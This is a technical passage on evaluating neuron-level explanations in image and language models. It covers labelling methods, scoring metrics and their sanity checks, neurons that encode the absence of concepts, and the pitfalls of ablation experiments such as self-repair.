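A one-word label can be too narrow. *Network Dissection* labels unit 106 of one scene classifier "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) found that the unit responds to sports fields in general. The paper's label joins bullrings, pitches, tennis courts, baseball fields and several other places with "or", excludes football fields and railings with "and not", and has an IoU of 0.17.

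They could not try every formula, since their probing dataset has 1,105 concepts and a formula may contain up to ten. Instead they used a beam search, which starts with the ten best single concepts, extends each with every other concept, keeps the ten best results and repeats. This search can discard a formula that would have led to a better one. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) introduces an algorithm that always finds the best formula, and shows that 10 to 40% of the earlier beam-search labels were not optimal when the concepts overlapped.

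The average IoU over the 512 units that Mu and Andreas studied rose from 0.059 for single concepts to 0.099 for formulas of up to ten concepts. Part of this increase comes from the length of the formulas. If a label has an IoU of 0.05, adding a concept with "or" raises the score when more than one in 21 of the newly covered pixels lies in an active region. A small concept with few examples can meet this condition by chance, and over a thousand concepts are available to the search. Measuring the IoU of the finished formulas on new images would show how much of the increase is not due to chance.

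The labels also describe only part of what the units do. In *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) measured the overlap in both directions for a network of the same type. On average, only 14% of a unit's most active area lay within the single concept used as its label, and the unit was active on only 15% of the concept's area. Formulas of three concepts raised these figures to 15% and 18%. These figures are the label's rule precision and rule recall, measured by area, and both are far below those of most taxiing rules. But matching a concept's outline is a harder test than matching whole images, because a unit that responds to a dog's head may be inactive on most of the dog.

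A "not" in a formula means that the unit is rarely active where the concept is present, not that the concept suppresses the unit.

### Confirming a label on new images

Sen Sarma and colleagues tested labels on images that had played no part in choosing them. In *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN* (Sen Sarma, Akkamahadevi and Hitzler, 2025), they trained a network to recognise ten kinds of scene and labelled the 64 neurons of a dense layer. For each neuron, they collected a positive set of images with at least 80% of its maximum activation and a negative set with at most 20%. A program then used the objects annotated in these images and a concept hierarchy based on Wikipedia to find a description that separates the sets. It scored each description by its coverage:

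coverage = (positive images that fit + negative images that do not fit) / (all images in both sets)

Coverage leaves out images that activate a neuron at between 20% and 80% of its maximum, where its response is hardest to explain. To test the labels, the team searched Google for up to 100 images of each concept. They counted a label as confirmed if the neuron was active on at least 80% of the images in a first batch of about 80. The labels of 32 of the 64 neurons passed. The table compares each neuron's response to these images with its response to images of other concepts.

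| Neuron and label | Coverage | Active on images of the concept | Active on other images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 47, crosswalk | 0.983 | 81.25% | 23.42% |
| 22, dishwasher | 0.945 | 96.20% | 24.58% |
| 19, snowy mountain | 0.975 | 97.50% | 46.58% |
| 28, cars | 0.903 | 97.50% | 72.79% |
| 9, field | 0.971 | 93.75% | 74.96% |
| 23, fence | 0.965 | 98.75% | 77.85% |

The confirmation rule ignores the last column. Neuron 9 responds to nearly all images of fields, but it also responds to three quarters of the other images. If one image in ten showed a field, the chance of a field given that the neuron is active would be

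(0.9375 × 0.10) / (0.9375 × 0.10 + 0.7496 × 0.90) ≈ 12%

so seeing the neuron active would tell an engineer almost nothing. For the crosswalk neuron, which has a lower confirmation score, the same calculation gives 28%. A neuron that is active on 75% of all images, whatever they show, would also have about an 18% chance of passing with an arbitrary label.

The threshold for "active" was probably zero, which would explain why the figures are so high. Sen Sarma and colleagues do not state the threshold, but they report each neuron's median activation on the other images. For all 32 neurons, this median is above zero exactly when the neuron was active on more than half of those images. The paper's text defines the last column as the response of other neurons to the same images, but this pattern supports reading it as the same neuron's response to other images. A higher threshold could make some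 labels more useful. For example, the "field" neuron's median activation was 4.38 on a second batch of field images and 1.43 on other images.

The team used this second batch, with about 20 images per concept, to test whether each neuron responded more strongly to its own concept. The difference was statistically significant for 29 of the 32 neurons. The exceptions were neuron 28 ("cars"), neuron 40 ("plant") and neuron 50, which also has the label "field". Five of the confirmed neurons were active on fewer than 80% of their concept's images in this batch, which is expected because several had only just passed the first time.

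Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, set a much higher threshold, the 99th percentile of a neuron's activations on the probing dataset. They first select neurons that respond far more strongly to a few images than to a typical one. They then crop the 20 images with the highest activations to their most active regions, group similar crops, and use CLIP to propose labels for each group. An image generator draws pictures of each label, and the activation rate is the share of these pictures on which the neuron's activation exceeds the threshold.

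One ResNet-18 neuron received two candidate labels, both based on images that activated it strongly. The activation rate was 0.26 for "small round beards" and 0.98 for "curly dense coat". Because the threshold is set so that only 1% of the probing images pass it, 0.98 is strong evidence that something in the coat pictures activates the neuron. But those pictures presumably also show other parts of the animal, and the neuron may respond to the muzzle. Even 0.26 is 26 times the rate for the probing images, perhaps because some of the bearded animals also had curly coats.

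On a ResNet-50, the method's labels had an average activation rate of 86.29%, compared with 57.91% for an earlier method that also uses CLIP. The gap is this large partly because the new method discards labels with below-average rates and then recomputes the average. Without this step, its average was 72.87%, still clearly higher than the earlier method's. The test also depends on how well the image generator can produce the images needed. The generator imitated satellite images poorly, and the average for a network trained on them was 75.45%. Pictures of a taxiway or a lymphoma could cause similar problems.

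### The "pets" neuron

Both studies measure how often images of the concept activate the neuron. The raters for *Network Dissection* judged the reverse, how often the neuron's most active regions show the concept. Oikarinen and colleagues use a small example to explain why neither measure is enough. Six images show a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and a neuron is active only on the three pets. Treating each label as a rule, "if the neuron is active, the concept is present", gives:

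| Label | Rule precision | Rule recall |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | 67% | 100% |
| Cat | 33% | 100% |
| Pet | 100% | 100% |
| Animal | 100% | 50% |

Rule precision cannot distinguish "pet" from "animal", because every image that activates the neuron shows an animal. Rule recall cannot distinguish "pet" from "dog" or "cat", because every dog and every cat activates the neuron. (The paper itself uses the names "precision" and "recall" the other way round.)

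The confirmation rates for the scene neurons and the activation rates for generated pictures are both forms of rule recall, so they favour labels that are too narrow. If the curly-coat neuron responded to every curly-haired animal, the label "curly black coat" would score just as well. A label that names only one of a neuron's several meanings would also pass.

### Tests with missing and extra labels

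Oikarinen and colleagues turned this example into two tests and applied them to 18 scores. The missing-labels test takes the correct concept for a neuron and deletes half of its positive labels at random. The extra-labels test adds positive labels to random images until the concept has twice as many positive labels as before. Both changes make the concept a worse description of the neuron, so a reliable score should fall. The researchers rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1 and measured the share of neurons whose score dropped by more than 0.001.

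The tests used real neurons in vision and language models and simulated neurons that matched a concept perfectly. A score had to fall for more than 90% of the neurons in every test. The table gives the results for real neurons.

| Score | Falls when labels are missing | Falls when there are extra labels | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99.41% | 99.92% | Yes |
| Cosine similarity | 99.45% | 99.26% | Yes |
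| AUPRC | 95.61% | 99.46% | Yes |
| F1 | 93.68% | 99.82% | Yes |
| IoU | 93.62% | 99.81% | Yes |
| Rule precision | 98.66% | 0.00% | No |
| Rule recall | 45.73% | 99.81% | No |
| Accuracy | 23.79% | 70.37% | No |
| AUC, neuron as detector of the concept | 52.81% | 99.99% | No |
| Difference in average activation | 59.81% | 99.34% | No |

Deleting labels at random does not change rule recall on average, so the score rises for some neurons and falls for others, which explains the 45.73%. Rule precision cannot fall when images gain labels. Accuracy, the share of images on which the neuron and the label agree, fails because most concepts are rare. Suppose 10 of 10,000 images show a concept and the neuron is active on exactly those ten. Adding ten false labels lowers accuracy only from 100% to 99.9%, but lowers F1 from 1 to 0.67.

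A score that otherwise passes can also fail because of how the researchers choose images. To save work, some studies take half of their sample from the images with the highest activations and half at random. With this sampling, correlation fell for only 60.26% of neurons in the extra-labels test, because the sample included too few images where the label applies but the neuron is inactive.

Random labels may seem unlike the mistakes people make, so Oikarinen and colleagues repeated the extra-labels test with real broader categories instead and got essentially the same results. Passing both tests is still only a minimum requirement, since a score that does so can have other weaknesses.

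### The five scores that passed

F1 and IoU need yes-or-no values, so the experimenter counts a neuron as active when its activation is, for example, among the top 5%. With TP for the images where the neuron is active and the concept is present, FP for those where only the neuron is active and FN for those where only the concept is present:

IoU = TP / (TP + FP + FN)

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

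Since F1 = 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU), both scores rank labels in the same order. *Network Dissection* applies the IoU formula to pixels instead of whole images.

Cosine similarity and correlation can use the activations without a threshold. They compare the list of a neuron's activations on all the images with the list of concept labels, 1 for present and 0 for absent. Cosine similarity uses the same formula here as for two concept vectors. Correlation first subtracts each list's average from its entries, then takes the cosine similarity.

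AUPRC is the area under the precision-recall curve. It is useful when the concept labels are graded, for instance when they come from a model such as CLIP. The experimenter lowers a threshold on the concept score step by step and, at each step i, measures two shares. Rᵢ is the share of the neuron's active images that are above the threshold, and Pᵢ is the share of images above the threshold that activate the neuron. The area is

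AUPRC = Σ (Rᵢ − Rᵢ₋₁) × Pᵢ

For the six animal images, the scores work out as follows:

| Label | IoU | F1 | Cosine similarity | Correlation | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| Pet | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Animal | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.71 | Undefined | 0.50 |

All five put "pet" first. Correlation is undefined for "animal" because a label that applies to every image does not vary.

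Oikarinen and colleagues warn that cosine similarity depends heavily on a neuron's average activation. If the "pets" neuron output 2 for pets and 1 for the other animals, instead of 1 and 0, its cosine similarity would be 0.89 with "pet" and 0.95 with "animal", so the wrong label would score higher. The neuron's correlation with "pet" would still be 1.

Correlation also did best in a second comparison, on neurons with a known meaning, such as the output neuron for each class. The researchers measured how reliably each score ranked correct labels above incorrect ones, where 1 is perfect. Correlation scored 0.88, cosine similarity 0.87, AUPRC 0.84, and F1 and IoU both 0.81. Rule recall alone scored 0.80, so F1 had almost no advantage over it here. Rule precision alone scored 0.67.

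A method can look much better or worse depending on which score is used. In *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026), a language model proposes a label, an image generator draws it, and the neuron's response guides the next proposal. The labels had an average AUC of 0.95, meaning that a picture of the concept activated the neuron more strongly than an ordinary image did about 95% of the time. But if only 10 of 10,000 images show a concept, and each activates the neuron more strongly than 95% of the other images do, about 500 images without the concept still activate it more strongly than those 10.

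Zaigrajew and colleagues acknowledge that AUC does not pass both sanity checks, so they also report correlations. Across all the networks, the average correlation between a neuron's activations and how well images fit the neuron's label was about 0.05. This was the best average of the four methods they compared, but it means the label accounts for less than 1% of the variation in activation. A vision-language model measured the fit, and its mistakes probably lowered the correlation. The neurons may also vary for many reasons that no short label could describe.

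### F1 and the taxiing rules

F1 condenses the precision and recall of a neuron rule into a single figure. On the TaxiNet validation images, the rule for "centre line absent" had a precision of 100% and a recall of 12%, so

F1 = 2 × 1.00 × 0.12 / (1.00 + 0.12) ≈ 21%

The rule for light skid marks, with figures of 93.4% and 95%, has an F1 of about 94%. F1 is closer to the lower of the two figures, so a rule that misses most of the images it should cover cannot get a high F1, even with perfect precision.

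But F1 does not take the base rate into account. With the image counts inferred earlier from the published percentages, one can compare three of the rules with a constant guess. The correlation between a rule and its concept is

correlation = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

where TN is the number of images that do not satisfy the rule and for which its conclusion is false.

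| Rule's conclusion | F1 of the rule | F1 of a constant guess | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre line absent | 21% | 20% | 0.33 |
| Shadow present | 82% | 45% | 0.78 |
| Centre line present | 96% | 94% | 0.61 |

The rule for "centre line present" has the highest F1 of the three, although always answering "present" would score nearly as well. The shadow rule ranks first by correlation, which is consistent with the comparison of precision and base rate. The rule for "centre line absent" barely beats a constant guess on F1, but it raised no false alarms, so an engineer might still want it in a monitor. Reporting precision and recall separately is more informative for this purpose.

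IoU has the same weakness. La Rosa and colleagues divided each neuron's activations into five ranges and found a formula for each. The formulas for the lowest range had the highest average IoU, 0.27, compared with 0.09 for the highest range. However, 93% of them were generic, such as "black or blue or grey", and the same kind of label appeared in every range of an untrained network. If the active area and the label each cover half of the images at random, the IoU is already 0.33. A score for a neuron label therefore needs a baseline from random labels or an untrained network, even if the score has passed the sanity checks.

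### Several concepts in one neuron, several neurons for one concept

Mu and Andreas inspected 128 neurons and judged 31% to be polysemantic, meaning active for at least some unrelated concepts. Of the other 88, 50 responded to clearly related things, such as different kinds of tower. Another 28 had a common theme that the words in the formula did not express. One, labeled "cradle or autobus or fire escape", seemed to detect vertical rails, for which the dataset has no word. The remaining ten detected a narrower version of an annotated concept, such as water that is not blue.

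The share of polysemantic neurons depends on which activations researchers examine. Mu and Andreas looked at the top 0.5%. La Rosa and colleagues looked at all five ranges and judged about 85% of neurons to be polysemantic, a higher share than Mu and Andreas found. One neuron responded to windmills, closets and amusement parks at different levels of activation. Both estimates rest on personal judgements about which concepts are related, and the generic labels in the lower ranges may account for part of the increase.

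A search for the single best label can miss this variety. *LINE*, for example, looks for the label with the highest average activation, and Zaigrajew and colleagues note that it may explore only one of a neuron's meanings. Even a correct label can then have low rule precision, because the neuron is also active for its other concepts.

In the concept-induction study, six of the 32 confirmed neurons had the label "snowy mountain", and a seventh had "snow, mountain". Snowy mountains are one of the ten scenes that the network was trained to recognise, so one would expect many neurons in a late layer to respond to them. The six may be near-copies of one another, or they may respond to different features of snowy mountains, such as white slopes and jagged outlines. Searching for images with the same label cannot distinguish these possibilities.

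Training does not require each concept to have its own neuron, because the next layer works with weighted sums. Suppose, as an invented example, that a layer has two neurons whose activations can be negative. Neuron A outputs s + t and neuron B outputs s − t, where s is 1 if the image shows snow and t is 1 if it shows trees:

| Image | Neuron A | Neuron B |
|---|---|---|
| Snow only | 1 | 1 |
| Trees only | 1 | −1 |
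| Snow and trees | 2 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

Neuron A is above zero for "snow or trees", and neuron B for "snow and not trees". Neither is a snow neuron, but the next layer can recover snow exactly as (A + B)/2 and trees as (A − B)/2. It can therefore compute anything it could have computed from separate neurons for snow and trees.

Bau and colleagues tested whether concepts line up with single neurons more often than with arbitrary directions. They applied a random rotation to the 256 activations of AlexNet's last convolutional layer, so that each new unit was a mixture of the original ones. The rotated layer held the same information, since the next layer could undo the rotation, but the number of distinct concepts matched by at least one unit fell by 80%. Concepts therefore line up with single neurons much more often than with arbitrary directions, which is a good reason to try labelling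 neurons. The match is only partial, however, because some neurons are polysemantic.

A neuron rule can identify a concept that is spread over several neurons. In the example, the rule "A > 0.5 and B > −0.5" picks out both kinds of image with snow and no others. If the four kinds of image are equally common, "A > 0.5" alone has a precision of 67% and a recall of 100% for snow, while "B > 0.5" alone has a precision of 100% and a recall of 50%. The concept vector that points equally along A and B does as well as the two-condition rule, because A + B is 2 with snow and 0 without it.

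## Absent concepts and neuron removal

The scores for neuron labels all compare a neuron's activity with concepts that the images show. But a neuron may be active because something is missing from an image. *What is Missing?* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues, 2026) calls this an encoded absence and reports that it is common in standard image classifiers. Such a neuron is easy to mislabel, and a network that relies on one can pass a test that covers only what is in the image.

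### How a neuron encodes an absence

Take two versions of an image x that are identical except that one contains a concept and the other does not. Let c be 1 for the version with the concept and 0 for the other, and let a be a neuron's activation. The neuron encodes the absence of the concept in that image if

a(x, c = 1) < a(x, c = 0)

The definition requires a causal effect, namely that adding the concept lowers the activation. Neither the "not" in a neuron label nor a neuron rule that concludes "centre line absent" implies such an effect.

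A neuron that responds to the absence of a concept needs a negative weight from a neuron that detects the concept, and a separate source of activation. Without that source, it would stay at zero whether or not the concept was present. The source can be another concept, an average over the previous layer, or the constant that the neuron adds to its weighted sum. For example, a neuron that computes max(0, snow − trees) is active when an image shows snow and no trees.

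Hesse and colleagues trained a tiny network to show that this can arise without anyone designing it. Each 32-by-32 image contains 8 to 12 pixels in mixtures of red and blue. Half of the images also contain one green pixel, and the network has to tell the two groups apart. In the trained network, one channel responds to red and blue and another to green. The output for "no green pixel" has a positive weight from the first channel and a negative weight from the second. This output averaged 0.22 on images without a green pixel. Adding one lowered it by 0.33, to −0.11, which is about as much as 15 of the other pixels would have raised it.

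Attribution methods estimate how much each pixel contributed to an output. For "no green pixel", a standard method highlighted only the red and blue pixels, and the patches that activated this output most also pointed only to those pixels. An engineer would probably label the output "red or blue pixel", although both groups of images contain the same number of red and blue pixels. A third method, which swaps parts of two images until the prediction changes, found the green pixel but could not show whether the network relied on its presence, its absence or both.

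The team proposes two simple changes. The first is to compute the attribution for an output on images of *other* classes, where the missing concept may be present and will show up as a negative contribution. The second is to search for the patches that lower a neuron's activation most, using its value before ReLU, because ReLU sets negative sums to zero and so makes a strongly suppressed neuron look the same as one with no input. Both changes revealed the green pixel. The result comes from the best of five training runs, so it shows that a network can learn to encode an absence but not how often this happens.

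### Inserting patches into photographs

The team looked for encoded absences in ImageNet classifiers. For each neuron in the last layer before the classification head, they found the 100 validation photographs that activated it most and pasted a 48-by-48-pixel patch, about 5% of a standard image, into a random corner of each. The table gives the average activation over all neurons. In VGG19 and ResNet-50, a neuron is a whole channel, and its activation is the average over all positions. For ViT-B/16, a transformer, the team used the lowest value at any position.

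| Network | No patch | Random patch | Least-activating patch | Most-activating patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 2.98 | 2.68 | 0.94 | 3.88 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| ViT-B/16 | −0.14 | −0.18 | −0.24 | −0.17 |

The random patches control for the damage that any pasted square does to a photograph. In VGG19, the random patches lowered the activation by 10%, while the least-activating patches lowered it by 68%. The effect in the transformer was much smaller.

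The same test shows that a "not" in Mu and Andreas's formulas does not mean the concept after it suppresses the neuron any more than a random patch does. On the VGG19 channels whose formula contained a "not", activation was 2.53 with a random patch and 2.51 with a patch showing the concept after "not". In ResNet-50, it was 0.15 with either patch.

The drop in VGG19 probably overstates how much the next layer's input changes. With patches of 64 by 64 pixels, the average fell to −0.38, so the team must have measured the channels before ReLU. Suppose a channel has the value 3 at every position and a patch lowers a quarter of the positions to −5. The average falls from 3 to 1 before ReLU, but only to 2.25 after it, because ReLU sets the negative values to 0. This matters less in ResNet-50, which adds the measured values to those from an earlier layer before applying ReLU, so negative values can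 cancel positive ones.

Least-activating patches had a statistically significant effect on all 512 channels of VGG19, 2,036 of 2,048 in ResNet-50 and 615 of 768 neurons in the transformer. Hesse and colleagues conclude that image classifiers systematically encode absences. However, their definition counts any family of image patterns with a common effect on the neuron as a concept. Almost every neuron has some negative weights, so some pattern will nearly always suppress it. An untrained network might give similar counts, and testing one would show how much of the effect comes from training.

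Looking at which patterns suppress a neuron is more informative. Several ResNet-50 channels that matter for one class responded to that class and were suppressed by parts of a similar one. A channel for Border Collies, for instance, had its lowest activations on patches from Leonbergers, another dog breed. This would help a network separate breeds that share most of their features. The evidence is a handful of examples, and the team picked three of eight patches by hand for each picture. The full sets showed that some channels encode the absence of several concepts.

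The team also checked whether suppression changes predictions. For each photograph that ResNet-50 classified correctly, they found the most important channel and pasted its eight least-activating patches along the borders. The prediction changed for 84% of the photographs, compared with 8% for random patches. But a Leonberger patch can change the prediction by adding evidence for "Leonberger". When the team prevented any neuron's activation from rising, the least-activating patches changed 8.2% of predictions and random patches changed 3.5%. So suppression alone changes some predictions, but most of the 84% came from activations that the patches raised.

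### A coloured patch in skin images

In the ISIC collection of skin-lesion photographs, benign lesions often appear next to a colourful patch. A network trained on these images may learn to treat the patch as a sign that the lesion is benign. Hesse and colleagues recreated this fault by adding a coloured patch to every benign training image and no malignant one.

They trained three versions of a ResNet-50 variant on 1,168 of these images. The first had no correction. Training penalized the second whenever the patch contributed to the "benign" output, and the third whenever it contributed to either output, including its negative effect on "malignant". They doubled the weight of the second model's penalty to make the comparison fair. The table gives accuracy on the 524 test images, averaged over five training runs. The last column is the average for the inverted bias, in which malignant lesions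 have the patch and benign ones do not.

| Correction | Benign, patch | Benign, no patch | Malignant, no patch | Malignant, patch | Inverted bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.04 | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Presence only | 0.96 | 0.66 | 0.88 | 0.17 | 0.41 |
| Presence and absence | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.43 | 0.59 |

The uncorrected model classified images almost entirely by the patch rather than the lesion. The second model did much better on images without a patch, but when a patch was present, it still labelled 83% of malignant lesions as benign.

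An explanation that uses only the concepts present in an image would not have revealed this second model's reliance on the patch. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model's benign score is always 1 and its malignant score for a malignant lesion is 3 without the patch and −1 with it. Adding the patch changes the prediction from "malignant" to "benign". But the benign score does not depend on the patch, so an explanation of why the model answered "benign" would give the patch no weight. Explaining the "malignant" answers on the training images would not help, because none of those images contains a patch.

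The measured attributions show the same problem. On test images with the training bias, the patch received 40% of the attribution in the uncorrected model, 8% in the second and 7% in the third. The two corrected models are almost identical by this measure, but one recognised 17% of the malignant lesions with a patch and the other 43%. When the team computed the second model's attribution for "malignant" on a benign image, the patch appeared as strong negative evidence.

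The third model is better, but Hesse and colleagues go too far in concluding that their strategy removes the bias. They cite its accuracy on unbiased test images, 0.81, which equals that of a model trained without the patch. Those images apparently contain no patches, since the accuracies for each class are the same as in the two "no patch" columns above. Adding a patch to malignant lesions still cut the third model's accuracy from 0.88 to 0.43. The team also used unbiased data to choose the strength of the penalty, and such data would not reveal a remaining response to the patch. Choosing it on images with patches in both classes might have worked better.

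Correcting for absence also helped in two variations. When only half of the training images had the bias, accuracy under inverted bias was 0.41 without correction, 0.46 with the presence penalty and 0.64 with both corrections. For a vision transformer, the figures were 0.16, 0.56 and 0.60, so correcting for absence added only four points.

### Imperfect interventions

The definition of an encoded absence assumes that one can add or remove a concept and leave everything else unchanged. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that this is impossible in a photograph. Removing a dog's snout, for example, means filling the gap with something, which may introduce a new concept. Attributions are also noisy, so a negative attribution does not guarantee an encoded absence.

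They therefore compared pasted patches with interventions that matched how they had generated the data. In the green-pixel network, both methods lowered the output from 0.22 to −0.11. For the skin images, adding the coloured patch in the original way lowered the "malignant" output from −0.06 to −0.73, while pasting it lowered the output to −0.98, overstating the effect by more than a third.

Removing a concept from an image has similar difficulties. Zaigrajew and colleagues used an image generator to remove only the object named in a neuron's label. Removing a volcano or a steam train reduced the activation of the neurons with those labels to nearly zero, which is good evidence that the objects drive them. But the generator sometimes failed to remove the object or left visible errors, so when a neuron's response changes unexpectedly, the cause may be a wrong label or a faulty edit.

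### Removing single neurons

Editing an image can show what drives a neuron. To find out whether the network needs the neuron, an experimenter has to switch it off. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, did this in three image classifiers, setting one unit at a time to zero. They compared the damage with the unit's class selectivity:

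selectivity = (m₁ − m₀) / (m₁ + m₀)

Here m₁ is the unit's average activation for the class that activates it most, and m₀ is its average over the other classes. A unit that responds to only one class scores 1, and a unit that responds equally to all of them scores 0.

Selective units were no more important than the rest. The correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was 0.095 in a network for handwritten digits and −0.428 in a network for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. The negative correlation came mainly from the early layers. Morcos and colleagues warned that explanations based on highly selective units might mislead. They also noted that they had measured selectivity for classes, not for concepts such as "bed", so their results may not apply to concept neurons.

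Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, showed that removing a unit can barely change overall accuracy but greatly reduce accuracy on particular classes. They removed a unit that responds to beds from an AlexNet trained on 365 kinds of place. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 points for youth hostels and 15 for bedrooms. A drop of 23 points in one class lowers the average over 365 classes by 0.06 points. Removing a waterfall unit lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points.

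For more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy by over 10 points for at least one class. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because each class has only 200 test images and the figure uses each unit's largest drop across 365 classes. Suppose removing a unit changed whether the network was right on a tenth of a class's images, equally often for better and for worse. The change in accuracy would have a standard deviation of 2.2 points, and the largest of 365 drops would typically be six or seven points by chance. Drops of 23 or 50 points are much larger than that.

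Zhou and colleagues confirmed that a unit's selectivity is a poor predictor of how much removing it lowers overall accuracy. But removing more selective units tended to cause larger drops in accuracy on the class most affected. The same was true of units that matched a visual concept, though the correlation was weaker, perhaps because many classes share a concept such as "bed". These results support the claim that a trained network uses some of its concept neurons.

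Removal experiments do not show that a network has to learn class-selective neurons. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) describes an experiment in which Leavitt and Morcos penalized class selectivity during training. The networks did not need selective neurons to perform well, and in some cases selectivity made them worse. According to *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023), removing selective neurons does more damage in the first rounds of training than later. A trained network may thus contain some neurons that were useful mainly while it was learning.

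### Dogs without "dog" neurons

In *Selective Fine-Tuning for Targeted and Robust Concept Unlearning*, Mansi, Kori and colleagues (2026) studied Stable Diffusion 1.5, which, unlike the classifiers above, generates pictures from text prompts. They looked for the "concept neurons" that most affect how well a picture matches a word. The generator still produced dogs after they switched off all 14 neurons they found for "dog". Switching off 23 neurons for "Van Gogh" removed the painter's style, but it also harmed unrelated pictures, such as one of a realistic man.

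Mansi and colleagues use "neuron" in an unusual sense, to mean a parameter in the layers that connect the text to the picture, so their count is not comparable with the number of neurons in a classifier. Their evidence consists of example pictures, with no comparison to switching off 14 random neurons.

They explain the result for dogs by suggesting that the information is spread across the whole network. The damage to other pictures fits with *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026), which compares the neurons selected for 40 concepts in an earlier version of Stable Diffusion. For some pairs of concepts from different categories, the intersection over union of the two sets reached 0.71. Switching off the neurons for one of these concepts would probably affect the other.

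### Why a null result is ambiguous

If removing a neuron doesn't change the output, the network may not use that neuron, or another part of the network may compensate for its loss. For example, three invented networks should each output 1 for an image with snow, and in each, neuron A outputs 1 when there is snow. In the first network, neuron B does the same, but the output depends only on B. In the second, the output is 1 if either neuron is active. In the third, the output is A + B, and B computes max(0, s − A), where s is a snow signal from an earlier layer.

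| Output for an image with snow | Intact | Without A | Without B | Without both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A is unused | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A and B are copies | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B is a backup for A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Removing A has no effect in any of the networks, although the third normally relies on A alone. The negative weight from A keeps the backup neuron B inactive until A is removed. No image would activate B in the intact network, so a method that labels neurons by their activations could not label B.

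Researchers have found backups of this kind in language models and call the effect self-repair. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) warns that removal can therefore underestimate a component's importance. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) gives a clear example in GPT-2-small, a language model with 144 attention heads, which move information between words. When the researchers removed one head at a time, eight known backup heads ranked near the bottom for importance. After they removed three primary heads, the backups ranked near the top.

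The obvious remedy is to remove several components together. Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, did this on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. They removed whole blocks, which are much larger than neurons, by replacing each block's output with its average. The smallest MambaVision model has six blocks of a type called Mamba and six attention blocks. The table gives the loss of accuracy in percentage points. (The sums follow from the published ratios by division.)

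| Blocks | Sum of six single removals | All six removed | All six, shuffled control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | 1.1 | 3.9 | 1.8 |
| Attention | 3.0 | 20.6 | 7.8 |

Removing the attention blocks together does almost seven times as much damage as removing them separately, so testing only single blocks would badly underestimate their effect. The control applies a change of the same size to the same blocks, but shuffles it across channels so that it no longer matches what the blocks had computed. This does less damage than the real removal, so disturbing the network six times does not fully explain the loss.

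For single blocks in this model, the shuffled change was about as harmful as the real removal, with an average difference of only 0.016 points. So the damage from removing one block mostly came from the size and location of the disturbance. The control can also do much more damage than the removal. In the first layer of DeiT-Small, a vision transformer, shuffling caused a drop of 10.1 points, while real removal caused a drop of only 1.4. Neuron experiments need a similar control, such as shifting the layer's activations by the same amount in a random direction.

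Testing groups of neurons is harder because there are so many possible groups. A layer of 512 neurons has 130,816 pairs and over 22 million groups of three, so an experimenter has to guess which neurons might replace each other. Concept labels can help. For instance, an experimenter could remove all the neurons labeled "snowy mountain" in a scene classifier together.

The effect of removing a neuron also depends on the value that replaces its activation. If a neuron encodes the absence of Leonberger features, setting it to zero gives the next layer the same signal as a photograph that contains them. Accuracy for Border Collies might then fall because of this false signal, even if other neurons could have identified the breed without the removed one. An alternative is to replace the activation with its average, but this did more damage than setting it to zero in the CIFAR-10 networks of Morcos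 and colleagues.

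## Tests in which the right answer is known

Explanations of an ordinary network can't be checked against a known right answer. When switching off a neuron leaves the output unchanged, for example, nobody can look up whether the network was using that neuron. Similarly, a heatmap may cover the bird in a photograph when the network relied on the branch behind it. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) points out that a network's shortcuts can differ greatly from human intuition, so an outline drawn by a person can't serve as the correct explanation. Some researchers therefore build cases in which they control part of the answer, by generating the images, making parts of an object removable, or planting a false cue in the training data.

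### Scenes generated by a program

SCENIC is a programming language for describing scenes. A program might place a car on a traffic island, 5 to 20 metres from the camera, at any time between 6:00 and 18:00. Each run picks new values within these limits, and a simulator turns them into an image. The experimenter knows the position, colour and model of every car without labelling the images.

Edward Kim (not the Kim who introduced TCAV), Pasareanu and colleagues (2019), in *A Programmatic and Semantic Approach to Explaining and Debugging*, used SCENIC with the video game Grand Theft Auto V to test SqueezeDet, an object detector for driving. They trained the detector on 10,000 images from the game and wrote programs for four difficult traffic situations. For each program, they generated 950 images for learning rules and another 950 for testing the rules. They counted an image as correct if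 the F1 score of the detector's boxes was above 0.8. With only one car in view, one extra box lowers F1 to 0.67, so an image may count as incorrect because the detector reported a car that wasn't there or because it missed one that was.

The rules resemble neuron rules, but their conditions describe the scene, and they predict whether the detector will be right or wrong. The team learned them with decision trees and with anchors, a method that starts from one example and looks for conditions under which the outcome almost always stays the same. Very few of the failures in the 950 test images satisfied the failure rules, so those images were of little use for checking them. The team therefore added each rule to its program as a constraint, generated 500 new images and counted how often the detector failed. They tried four versions of the method in each situation.

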